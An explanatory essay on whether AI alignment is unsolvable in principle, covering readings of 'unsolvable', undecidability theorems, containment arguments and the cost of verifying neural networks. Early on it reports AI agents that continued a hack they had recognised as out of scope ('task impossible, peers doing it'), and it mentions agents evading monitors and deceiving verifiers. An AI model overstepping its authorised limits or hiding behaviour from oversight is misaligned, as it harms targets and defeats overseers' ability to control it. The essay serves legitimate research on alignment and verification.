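# How likely is it that AI alignment is unsolvable in principle?

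## What would it mean for alignment to be unsolvable in principle?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue, and keep pursuing, what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Gerrit Großmann, 2026) traces the worry back to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Most alignment research assumes that a solution exists, but a minority of researchers doubt it. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that nobody has established the assumption "by any rigorous means" and puts the burden of proof on those who call the problem solvable.

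A real case illustrates the main terms. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took part in a hack that involved the AI developer OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the hack and classed it as a misalignment incident. According to Großmann, the agents produced text that identified the attack as outside the intended scope, but they carried on. One agent's stated reasons were "task impossible, peers doing it".

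Alignment failed here in the sense that the agents did something nobody intended. Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever its goals. An operator who cut the agents off halfway through the hack would have had control over misaligned agents. Verification means establishing, by proof or other sufficient evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as never attacking outside infrastructure. A superhuman system is an AI that outperforms the best humans at most intellectual tasks. Most arguments for unsolvability concern superhuman systems, because people can check a weaker system's work but may be unable to check the work of one that is better than they are.

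### Three claims under one name

People who call alignment unsolvable do not all make the same claim, and neither do people who call it solvable. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the problem before writing his own, which asks how humanity can stay safely in control of a superior intelligence and still benefit from it. In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Remmelt (2025) noticed that researchers tend to assert solvability in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, such as that humans can align with other humans.

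The weakest claim, the universal reading, is that no method can correctly judge or align every possible AI system. Computer science has similar theorems, such as Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for answering non-trivial questions about what programs do. These theorems don't prevent people from building particular programs that they can verify. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but any programmer can write a program that prints one word and stops, and can prove that it stops. Yampolskiy grants the same for simple AI. Anyone with the source code can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he counts it as fully controllable.

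On the certified-system reading, alignment is unsolvable if nobody can build a superhuman system and also know that it is aligned, however simple or cautious the design. An aligned superhuman system might still exist, and people might even build one by luck, but they would have no way to tell it from a misaligned system that was good at deceiving them.

On the existence reading, no aligned superhuman system is possible, where "possible" means compatible with logic and the laws of nature, whether or not anyone could build one starting from the present. Yampolskiy takes this position. He writes of a safe design for superintelligence that "no such design is possible; it doesn't exist", chiefly on the ground that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones.

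Each claim is stronger than the one before it. If no aligned superhuman system can exist, nobody can know that they have one. And if nobody can ever know that they have one, nobody can have a method that dependably aligns every system, because they could apply it to a superhuman system and know that the result was aligned. (A method that only judges whether a system is aligned, and cannot repair it, would also need an aligned candidate to approve.) The implications do not run the other way, as the one-word program and the honest stranger illustrate. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from people who prove something like the universal reading and then claim to have proved the existence reading.

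### Two uses of the word "impossible"

Whichever reading someone defends, they need to support the claim of impossibility. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early and prominent writer on AI risk, distinguishes two senses of "impossible". Sometimes people mean that something can be proved impossible from stated axioms. For example, they understand gears well enough to prove that no set of gears obeying known physics makes a perpetual motion machine. Otherwise they mean "I can't see any way to do that", which describes what the speaker knows and can change after a few years of study. Yudkowsky admits that he had always used the word in this second sense. He once dismissed Friendly AI, his early name for aligned AI, as obviously impossible, but later came to regard it as extremely difficult.

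Yampolskiy quotes this distinction and says he is seeking a proof. He also quotes Yudkowsky's argument against hasty claims of impossibility. Calling aligned AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. This objection applies most strongly to the existence reading, which covers all possible designs. It does not apply to the universal reading, which is true if every method fails on at least one system.

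Even an impossibility proof holds only under its assumptions. Nobody can trisect an arbitrary angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but two marks on the ruler make it possible. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton's similar remark that someone who proves no X can solve problem Y should look carefully at methods outside X. In arguments about alignment, X usually depends on assumptions about which systems people might have to deal with and what they can observe about them.

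### A lock that no key can open

All three readings differ from practical intractability, where a solution exists but people will not find it with the time and resources they have. Suppose one lock has its bolt welded to the frame, so no key can open it, while another has a key somewhere in a heap of ten billion. Someone trying one key per second would need about 317 years to get through the heap. Anyone with only one night would fail at both locks, and the failures would look the same from the outside. But more time, more people, or a note saying where the key is would help open the second lock and not the first.

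In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky imagines that people get a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. He thinks they could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of a simple idea that came late is from neural networks. For decades, most of them used the sigmoid, a complicated function that passes training signals poorly through many layers, until researchers found that max(x, 0) works much better.

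Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, expects failure because researchers face a deadline and must get things right on the first critical try. A sufficiently powerful misaligned system would leave nobody to try again. He thinks ordinary science could solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries, and he expressly does not claim that it is impossible in principle. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) had left open whether the problem might be "humanly impossible", meaning that a solution exists but is beyond human ability. That would still be practical intractability, though an extra century might not be enough to overcome it.

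Whether alignment is unsolvable in principle or only unsolved so far matters for policy. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which MIRI calls for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. If a solution exists, the halt would last until someone found it. If none exists, the halt would be permanent, and anyone who backs it should know that.

### A guarantee, or a risk that people would accept

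What "unsolvable" means depends on how much safety counts as a solution. Yampolskiy requires complete safety. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe, and that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yudkowsky, in the MIRI essay, does not demand provable alignment or absolute certainty. He would accept a powerful system that carries out some very large engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

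The same facts can make alignment unsolvable by one of these standards and solvable by the other. No AI system meets a standard of 100%, if only because hardware fails and people make mistakes in specifications. No bridge meets it either, and nobody concludes that bridge-building is unsolvable. If the standard is certainty, the existence reading is almost trivially true, and people learn very little about AI from it. If the standard is instead, say, a chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand over the system's lifetime, the question is open, even if someone proves that nobody can give a guarantee.

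Großmann answers that even a small failure rate makes a failure likely over enough uses. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one failure per million uses, the chance is about 63% after a million uses and above 99.99% after ten million. Großmann adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure widely. The arithmetic is correct, but it only gives a target for the failure rate. At one failure per billion uses, for example, the chance of a failure in a million uses is 0.1%. The calculation also counts all failures alike, though most mistakes by a deployed system are far from catastrophic.

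*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reports a more worrying result from a mathematical model, in which catastrophic outcomes remain possible for a wide class of alignment tests, even where researchers can enforce strong guarantees. The paper acknowledges that the model is unlikely to represent the real situation perfectly, and a catastrophe can be possible without being probable. It also suggests a way out that fits Lipton's advice to look outside X, which is to use AI designs that do not maximise a score. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best.

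### Großmann's case against guarantees

Großmann's paper, from November 2026, is among the most recent full statements of the case against solvability. Its central technical claim is that even when people agree on a concrete target, nobody can in general construct or certify a system that meets it in open-ended deployment, where nobody could list the conditions beforehand. Großmann reviews the tools developers have. Checking a system against a formal specification is computationally very hard in the worst case, and for some classes of system it is undecidable, meaning no single algorithm always gives the right answer. Monitors miss some harms and become less reliable when agents know they are being watched. Training optimises a proxy, such as a model of human ratings, and Großmann cites experiments in which stronger optimisation of the proxy first improved and then reduced performance on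 the real objective.

Großmann does not claim that every alignment problem is unsolvable. Developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and they can explicitly write down targets such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. Großmann describes the theorems as worst-case results, meaning that they concern the hardest instances, and accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

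Großmann's theorems support the universal reading, and the paper never asserts the existence reading. Its conclusion points towards the certified-system reading, but the step from the theorems to that reading is weak. Großmann defends worst-case analysis on the ground that a general guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. But "general" can mean across all systems or across all situations. A builder needs a guarantee for one chosen system across all the situations it will meet, and a theorem about the hardest systems does not bear on that. Some of the paper's other material is relevant. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that finite observations cannot generally certify a property over an unbounded range of inputs, which is a problem for anyone who relies on testing alone. The evidence about monitoring and training mostly concerns present methods, so it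 is closer to "I can't see any way" than to proof.

Großmann also discusses groups of AI systems, citing an experiment in which teams of AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. If that holds widely, aligning each system would not make society safe. This is a reason for concern, but it is not evidence that alignment is unsolvable.

### Aligned to what?

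Großmann begins with an older objection, that human values give no single, fixed target. People disagree with one another and with themselves, what they really want is hard to find out, and their values change. AI systems may even cause some of the change. If wide use of AI makes people more relaxed about machines that act on their own, then the systems have shifted the standard by which people judge them. Judging by results doesn't help either. Großmann imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. That AI was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but if transformers went on to cause severe harm, a test by consequences would relabel it as misaligned decades later.

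Disagreement between people can leave an AI system with no consistent group preference to match. Yampolskiy quotes a definition by Worley, under which an AI system A is aligned with a human H over a set of choices X if, for all x and y in X, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). Here U_H and U_A are scores for how strongly each party prefers an option, so the system has to rank the options as the human does. Suppose H is instead a group of three people whose collective preference is decided by majority vote. Ann ranks policy a above b above c, Ben ranks b above c above a, and Carla ranks c above a above b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. No numbers satisfy U(a) > U(b) > U(c) > U(a), so there is no U_H for the system to match.

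The usual reply is that alignment does not need one set of values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A system that follows one user's instructions needs no theory of the good, and Ann, Ben and Carla's cycle does not arise. But following instructions has its own problems. In Yampolskiy's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, and it immediately stops in the middle of the highway.

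For systems that serve many people, Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than true ones. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that the right target is whatever principles come out of a fair process. Ann, Ben and Carla could agree in advance how to break a tie, which would give them an answer even though their preferences alone don't.

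Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct value system but replies that it only moves the problem, from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but people have long experience with defining fair processes. Every voting procedure lacks some attractive property, and societies get by with imperfect procedures anyway. Two other criticisms are stronger. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that three current techniques (crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on written principles) fail to give an AI system's outputs enough justification or political legitimacy on morally controversial questions. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), agreement on procedure leaves the other sources of misalignment in place. Developers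 may still fail to make a system pursue a target that everyone accepts.

The lack of an agreed target matters more the more people ask of alignment. It is a serious obstacle to building a system meant to embody human values in full, but a minor one for Yudkowsky, who counts alignment as solved if anybody survives, since people who disagree about free speech or sexuality mostly agree that people should survive. Großmann replies that a target limited to catastrophes assumes people can identify the catastrophes in advance. That is a fair point about slow social harms and a weaker one about a system that sets out to kill its makers. The difficulty is not special to superhuman systems, since every government that serves a divided public also lacks an agreed target.

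### What would settle each reading

People have to agree on a target and a level of risk before they can test any of the readings. Even then, the existence reading is hard to refute by example, because an aligned system that nobody can certify would convince nobody. In practice, refuting it would take either a certified system, which would also refute the certified-system reading, or an indirect proof that some aligned design is possible.

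| Reading | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: no method correctly judges or aligns every possible AI system | A theorem that every method fails on at least one system | One method, with a proof that it works on any system |
| Certified-system: nobody can build a superhuman system and know that it is aligned | A proof that, for every superhuman system people could build, all the evidence they could obtain fits a misaligned system equally well | One superhuman system, with a proof or other sufficient evidence that it is aligned |
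| Existence: no aligned superhuman system is possible | A contradiction derived from "aligned" and "superhuman" together, on premises that hold for every design | One certified system, or an indirect proof that an aligned one is possible |

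## Do undecidability theorems show that a superhuman system cannot be verified?

Most arguments that alignment is unsolvable rest on judgement, but a few use theorems from computability theory, the study of which problems algorithms can solve. Nearly all of these theorems go back to Alan Turing's 1930s proof about whether computer programs ever stop. They establish a version of the universal reading, and several writers also take them to support the certified-system reading. Supporting the certified-system reading requires a further step, from all programs to the one program somebody wants to run.

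### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches 0. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No single procedure can do this correctly in a finite time in every case.

1. Suppose someone has written the procedure, and call it D. For any program p and input x, D(p, x) gives the answer "stops" or "runs forever", and the answer is always right.
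2. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another program's text as its input. Write a new program, G, which takes the text of any program p and runs D(p, p). The result is a prediction of what p does when its input is its own text.
3. If the prediction is "stops", G goes into an endless loop. If it is "runs forever", G stops immediately.
4. Now run G on its own text. If D(G, G) is "stops", G loops forever. If D(G, G) is "runs forever", G stops. D is wrong either way, which contradicts step 1.

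The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so the same construction defeats any candidate, even one that a superhuman system wrote. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares G to an author who looks up a library catalogue's prediction of whether they will write a sequel, then does the opposite.

If a program eventually stops, anyone can confirm this by running it. But no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does. If one existed, people could run it alongside any program, and either the program or the method would eventually finish. They would then know whether the program stops, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no general method can do this. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle,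 where waiting can confirm that it boils but never that it won't.

Turing proved that every checker meant to decide whether programs stop fails on some program, but no single program makes every checker fail. Suppose G is a program constructed so that checker D fails on it. If D answers that G stops, anyone who sees that answer can work out that G will loop.

### What Rice's theorem covers

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind.

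The property has to concern a program's behaviour, meaning its outputs for given inputs, rather than the form of its code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is a question about form that can be settled by counting. "Non-trivial" means only that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem concerns checkers that must give a correct yes or no for every program, so it does not apply to a checker that may answer "don't know" or that only has to deal with programs of a particular form.

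The proof shows that any such checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the letter X. To find out whether a program M stops on an input i, we could write a new program that runs M on i without printing anything and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when M stops, so the checker would settle every halting question. The same method works for any other non-trivial property, with a suitable behaviour in place of printing X.

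Under any definition of "aligned" based on a system's behaviour, some programs would be aligned and others would not. Rice's theorem would then apply, so no checker could correctly decide for every program whether it is aligned.

### The reduction of Alfonseca and colleagues

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) made the connection to AI explicit, with an argument first circulated in 2016. The argument assumes a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans, and a controller that runs R if and only if the answer is no. A program called HaltHarm takes any computation T and its input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then runs a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts, so a program that computed Harm correctly in every case would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

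Pérez-Acle gives an example of such a program. It checks the even numbers from 4 up and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unsettled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is that every even number above 2 is such a sum. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and it did nothing forbidden, as expected, since nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

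Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from HaltHarm to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any computation, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that containing such a machine is incomputable.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly, requiring the controller to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything is useless, but it never lets harm through, and no theorem rules it out. Useful controllers may exist between that one and a perfect one. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a checker can be built so that its only errors are refusals of safe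 programs, and people worried about catastrophe would happily accept those errors in exchange for safety.

### Violations that anyone can confirm, compliance that no one can

Pérez-Acle's paper separates these two kinds of error. In its example, an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time, and Pérez-Acle asks for which rules such evidence can show whether a program complies.

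| Rule for programs | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can finite evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

If a rule prohibits an operation, a record of the program performing it proves a violation, and nothing the program does later can undo that. A clean record doesn't prove compliance, because the next step may be the forbidden one. For a rule against leaking secrets, a finite record may not prove a violation either. Suppose a program runs twice, with a different secret memo each time, and publishes a line in one run but nothing so far in the other. Either the program is leaking information about the memo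 or the second run is slow, and we can't determine which by waiting any finite time. A finite record also can't prove that a program has kept or broken a promise to answer every request, since an unanswered request may still get its answer, and answering one request doesn't guarantee an answer to the next.

Alignment includes duties as well as prohibitions, because an aligned system has to keep doing what people want. According to Pérez-Acle's results, duties are harder to certify than prohibitions. He suggests writing rules so that a visible act establishes compliance. For example, a rule could require a system to publish a signed statement before acting. Once the system has published the statement, its later behaviour cannot undo that.

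### Time limits and finite machines

Real systems run under time limits on computers with finite memory, so no question about their behavior is undecidable in the strict sense. With a limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof reuses Turing's trick, with a program that runs the checker on its own code, then breaks the rule if the verdict was "permitted" and does nothing if it was "forbidden". If the verdict comes while the program still has time to act on it, the verdict is wrong, so a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit.

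Limiting programs to finite memory helps even less. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and in the worst case a checker needs on the order of 2^m steps. With one kilobyte of memory, the number of states has 2,467 digits. A checker that is always right also needs more memory than the programs it checks, up to constant factors. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that people would need a larger computer to check each computer, and a still larger one to check that.

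The results above concern the hardest programs. To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, between 4 and 24 instructions long. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation, mostly early in their runs. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test that watched 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2%. Watching 16 steps cut this to 2.9%, and 32 steps to 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program of any length. However long it ran, the test for leaks wrongly flagged up to 0.37% of the programs that did not leak, because these output the same endless sequence at different speeds in their two runs.

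Pérez-Acle also built the self-checking program for each of eight gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole time limit was right at all eight limits he tried. The seven faster ones, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

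That is less comforting for AI than it sounds. Random strings of instructions are a poor model of a superhuman system, as Pérez-Acle accepts, and a misaligned system that is good at deceiving people is much more like the adversary. But the adversarial program beats only a gatekeeper who must decide whether every program is safe. A gatekeeper who instead refuses any program that lacks a valid proof of safety will turn away some safe programs, but an adversary cannot trick that gatekeeper into admitting an unsafe one.

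### Two more impossibility results from 2026

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes one interaction with an AI system, together with the policy that governs it, as a string x. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) measures how much information x contains, and is defined as the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan shows that once n is large enough, a fixed, sound proof system cannot prove the joint statement "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, and then print x. The length of that program grows only with the number of digits in n, so for large n it would be shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

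The theorem does not prove Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity. It concerns the joint statement that a case is compliant and highly complex, and the unprovable part may be the complexity. For example, if a policy requires a car to stay below a speed limit, a checker can confirm compliance from the recorded speed, however much unpredictable camera data the record also contains. Hasan's recommendation that every output come with its own proof of compliance is sensible, but it only works if compliance can be proved in each case.

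Gumbau Mezquita starts from Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He takes the finite structures to represent possible hardware configurations. If they do, restricting AI to finite machines does not provide a general method of certifying safety across all of them. He is arguing against Melo and colleagues, who propose finite systems as the way to avoid undecidability. He accepts that any single finite system can be checked in principle, although the check may take impossibly long.

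He wants a guarantee across all configurations because a very capable system may rewrite itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under modification, so, like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a method that works for all such systems. Suppose a designer builds a system that can install a new version of itself only after a fixed proof checker, which the system cannot alter, accepts a proof that the new version is safe. The system would miss some safe improvements, but it could keep changing without ever losing the property. Gumbau Mezquita counts this kind of arrangement as a sacrifice of generality. He is right, but how much capability the system would lose is an empirical question that his theorems don't answer.

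### From every program to one program

People often use the theorems to draw conclusions about particular systems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), for example, argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. There is some truth to this, because undecidability can apply to a single program if that program can run any other program it receives as input. No algorithm can determine in advance, for every input, whether such a program will stop.

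But a system can be unpredictable in some respects and still be verifiable in the respects people care about. Suppose a program can carry out any computation but can display only digits. Nobody can predict in general which digits it will display or whether it will ever finish, but anyone who reads the code can prove that it will never display a letter. Likewise, in Pérez-Acle's simulations, any program without the forbidden instruction is safe, however complicated it is. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out this kind of proof by assuming that the superintelligent machine's language includes a harmful operation and that arbitrary computations can reach it.

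People can know that a program is safe even if a particular checker never certifies it. Pérez-Acle shows that, for any sound checker, there is a safe program of about the same length as the checker that the checker never certifies. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does harm if it finds one. Since the checker is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and harms nobody. Anyone who follows this argument knows that the program is safe, because they reason that the checker is sound, which the checker itself does not do.

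In Pérez-Acle's notation, P is the set of all safe programs and O is the set of programs that a gatekeeper must let through. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P, so O ⊆ A ⊆ P. When O is all of P, the theorems make this impossible. But for a developer who wants to run one AI system, O has only one member. A list with one entry is trivial to check, so the only difficulty is proving that the entry belongs to P, and Rice's theorem does not apply to that problem.

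Software engineers do prove such things. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4, the core of an operating system, took 8,700 lines of C code, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a much cheaper case. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its Claude models prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each will exit without a crash or a memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test them all.

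Freedom from crashes is a non-trivial property of what programs do, so no algorithm can decide it for every program. But Claude proved it for these libraries, which, unlike seL4, were not designed for verification.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to convey how hard containment would be, but the problem also illustrates the same gap. A busy beaver is the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether about 40 machines with five states ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that question for every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof.

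Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification only works for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a fully general programming language, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. The state of the world is a real problem, because whether an action harms people depends on how the world responds, and nobody has a mathematical model of the world good enough to prove much about that. The programming language is not an obstacle, since engineers have verified seL4, which is written in C, a general-purpose language. Sensors and complicated inputs are not obviously an obstacle either, because a proof can cover every possible input at once.

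Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could establish that a superhuman system's proof was valid even if no human would ever have found it. They could do this without being able to follow the system's reasoning in general. Gumbau Mezquita argues that anything able to audit a general system would have to be a general system too, and would itself need auditing, but a proof checker is only a small piece of verified code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when it constructs a proof, because the checker will reject it.

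This removes one argument for the certified-system reading but does not refute it. Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem would still hold in a world full of certified aligned systems, so learning about them should hardly change anyone's degree of belief that no such system can exist. To prove the certified-system reading from computability, someone would have to show that every superhuman system is among the programs whose safety people cannot prove, and no theorem so far comes close. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes only that deductive impossibility results like these rule out 100% guarantees of security, even though Yampolskiy is the most prominent defender of unsolvability.

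### Systems that halt by design

Melo and colleagues accept that no one can verify an arbitrary AI model, but they stress the word "arbitrary". They propose building systems only from a finite set of components and operations that people have proved to be aligned. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and each is guaranteed to be aligned because of how it was built.

Melo and colleagues' main requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network already meets it, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps for each input. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check each output, so the problem is decidable. This is infeasible in practice, because even 40 characters of text make 320 bits, and 2^320 is about 2 × 10^96. They therefore propose a filter. A judge function checks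 each output before release, and if the output fails the check, the system returns a harmless default. The combined system then passes the judge's check on every input, whatever the network has learned.

The guarantee can disappear when developers run the network in a loop to make an AI agent. Each step halts, but the loop may not, and a judge that looks at one output at a time does not evaluate the whole course of action. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a score U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is stronger because the score gives a system reason to stop only if training has made the system pursue that score, and whether training does so is a large part of the alignment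 problem.

Guaranteeing that a program halts is also not enough to make alignment decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some computation T for n steps, and does harm if T has finished by then. It halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if T never finishes, so a general method for checking the safety of such programs would solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the input, and a real system needs that limit as well as the counter.

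They acknowledge that a system that always halts can still be misaligned, and that an agent can do lasting damage before its counter runs out. The same filter that makes a system satisfy a good judge would also make it satisfy a malicious one. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function.

### No specification, and no proof to go with the network

Every proof of correctness shows that a program meets a written specification. For the 123 libraries, the specification was short: no crashes, no memory errors, and no failed internal checks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells software verification, stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes the bottleneck. Claude's proofs rely on models of the processor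 and the Linux operating system, so they don't apply if the real machine behaves differently.

Nobody has a formal specification of "aligned". Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the function Harm has a definition, and Melo and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the judge. Developers can specify narrower things, such as which files an agent may open or which operations need a human's approval, and they could prove that a superhuman system respects those limits. Much of that would be control rather than alignment, and it would not cover harms that pass through permitted channels, such as a message that persuades an operator to make a disastrous decision.

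A second gap would remain even with better specifications. People wrote the 123 libraries without proofs, but the code is readable, its loops end for a reason, and its checks are there on purpose. A prover can find those reasons and make them rigorous. A neural network isn't written this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and it leaves no explanation on which to base a proof. Networks always halt, so undecidability is not the obstacle, but checking them exhaustively takes a very large amount of computation in the worst case.

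People could get around part of this gap by having an untrusted system write ordinary software and prove that the software is correct. Kleppmann says he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code. The system would remain unverified, but people could rely on its software, at least for tasks they can specify exactly.

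## Can testing or checking ever establish that a trained system is aligned?

The obstacle to verifying a neural network is the amount of computation needed to check every input, not undecidability. Running the network on a sample of inputs leaves most of its behaviour unseen. Several researchers infer from this that nobody could ever know that a superhuman system is aligned, which is the certified-system reading of "unsolvable".

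### What a complete check would cost

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much work they need. A yes-or-no question is NP-complete if the right evidence quickly confirms a "yes", and if a fast way to answer it would give a fast way to answer every other question with this property. An example is whether a very large sudoku has a solution, because a completed grid is easy to check and hard to find. A coNP-complete question is defined the same way, except that the evidence confirms a "no". "Is this network safe on every input?" is typical, because one unsafe input proves the answer is no. Nobody has found a fast method for either kind of question, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

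*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Each unit computes max(x, 0), so it is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed on-off pattern, the problem reduces to linear arithmetic, which a standard method solves quickly. But n units have up to 2^n patterns, so 300 units have up to about 2 × 10^90.

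The same paper also shows that this sometimes matters little in practice. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that puts off the choice between on and off. It lets a unit's input and output disagree for a while, repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the repairs fail. They ran it on 45 networks of 300 units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property they proved is that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier tools could handle 10 to 20 units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), on the convolutional networks common in image recognition, also reports that splitting is often unnecessary. Today's largest AI models have millions of times as many parameters as the aircraft networks, so the method is unlikely to work on them as it stands.

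Transformers can be harder still to check. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied simplified transformers in which each position attends to only one other position. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Such problems provably have no fast general method. This one is hard because a small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with its size, so the shortest input it accepts may be about that long. With N = 10, the number of symbols in that input would have 309 digits.

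Some inputs are too long for anyone ever to type. If we consider only inputs short enough to write down, checking that a transformer is safe on all of them is no harder than a coNP-complete problem, because people can confirm an unsafe input by running the transformer on it.

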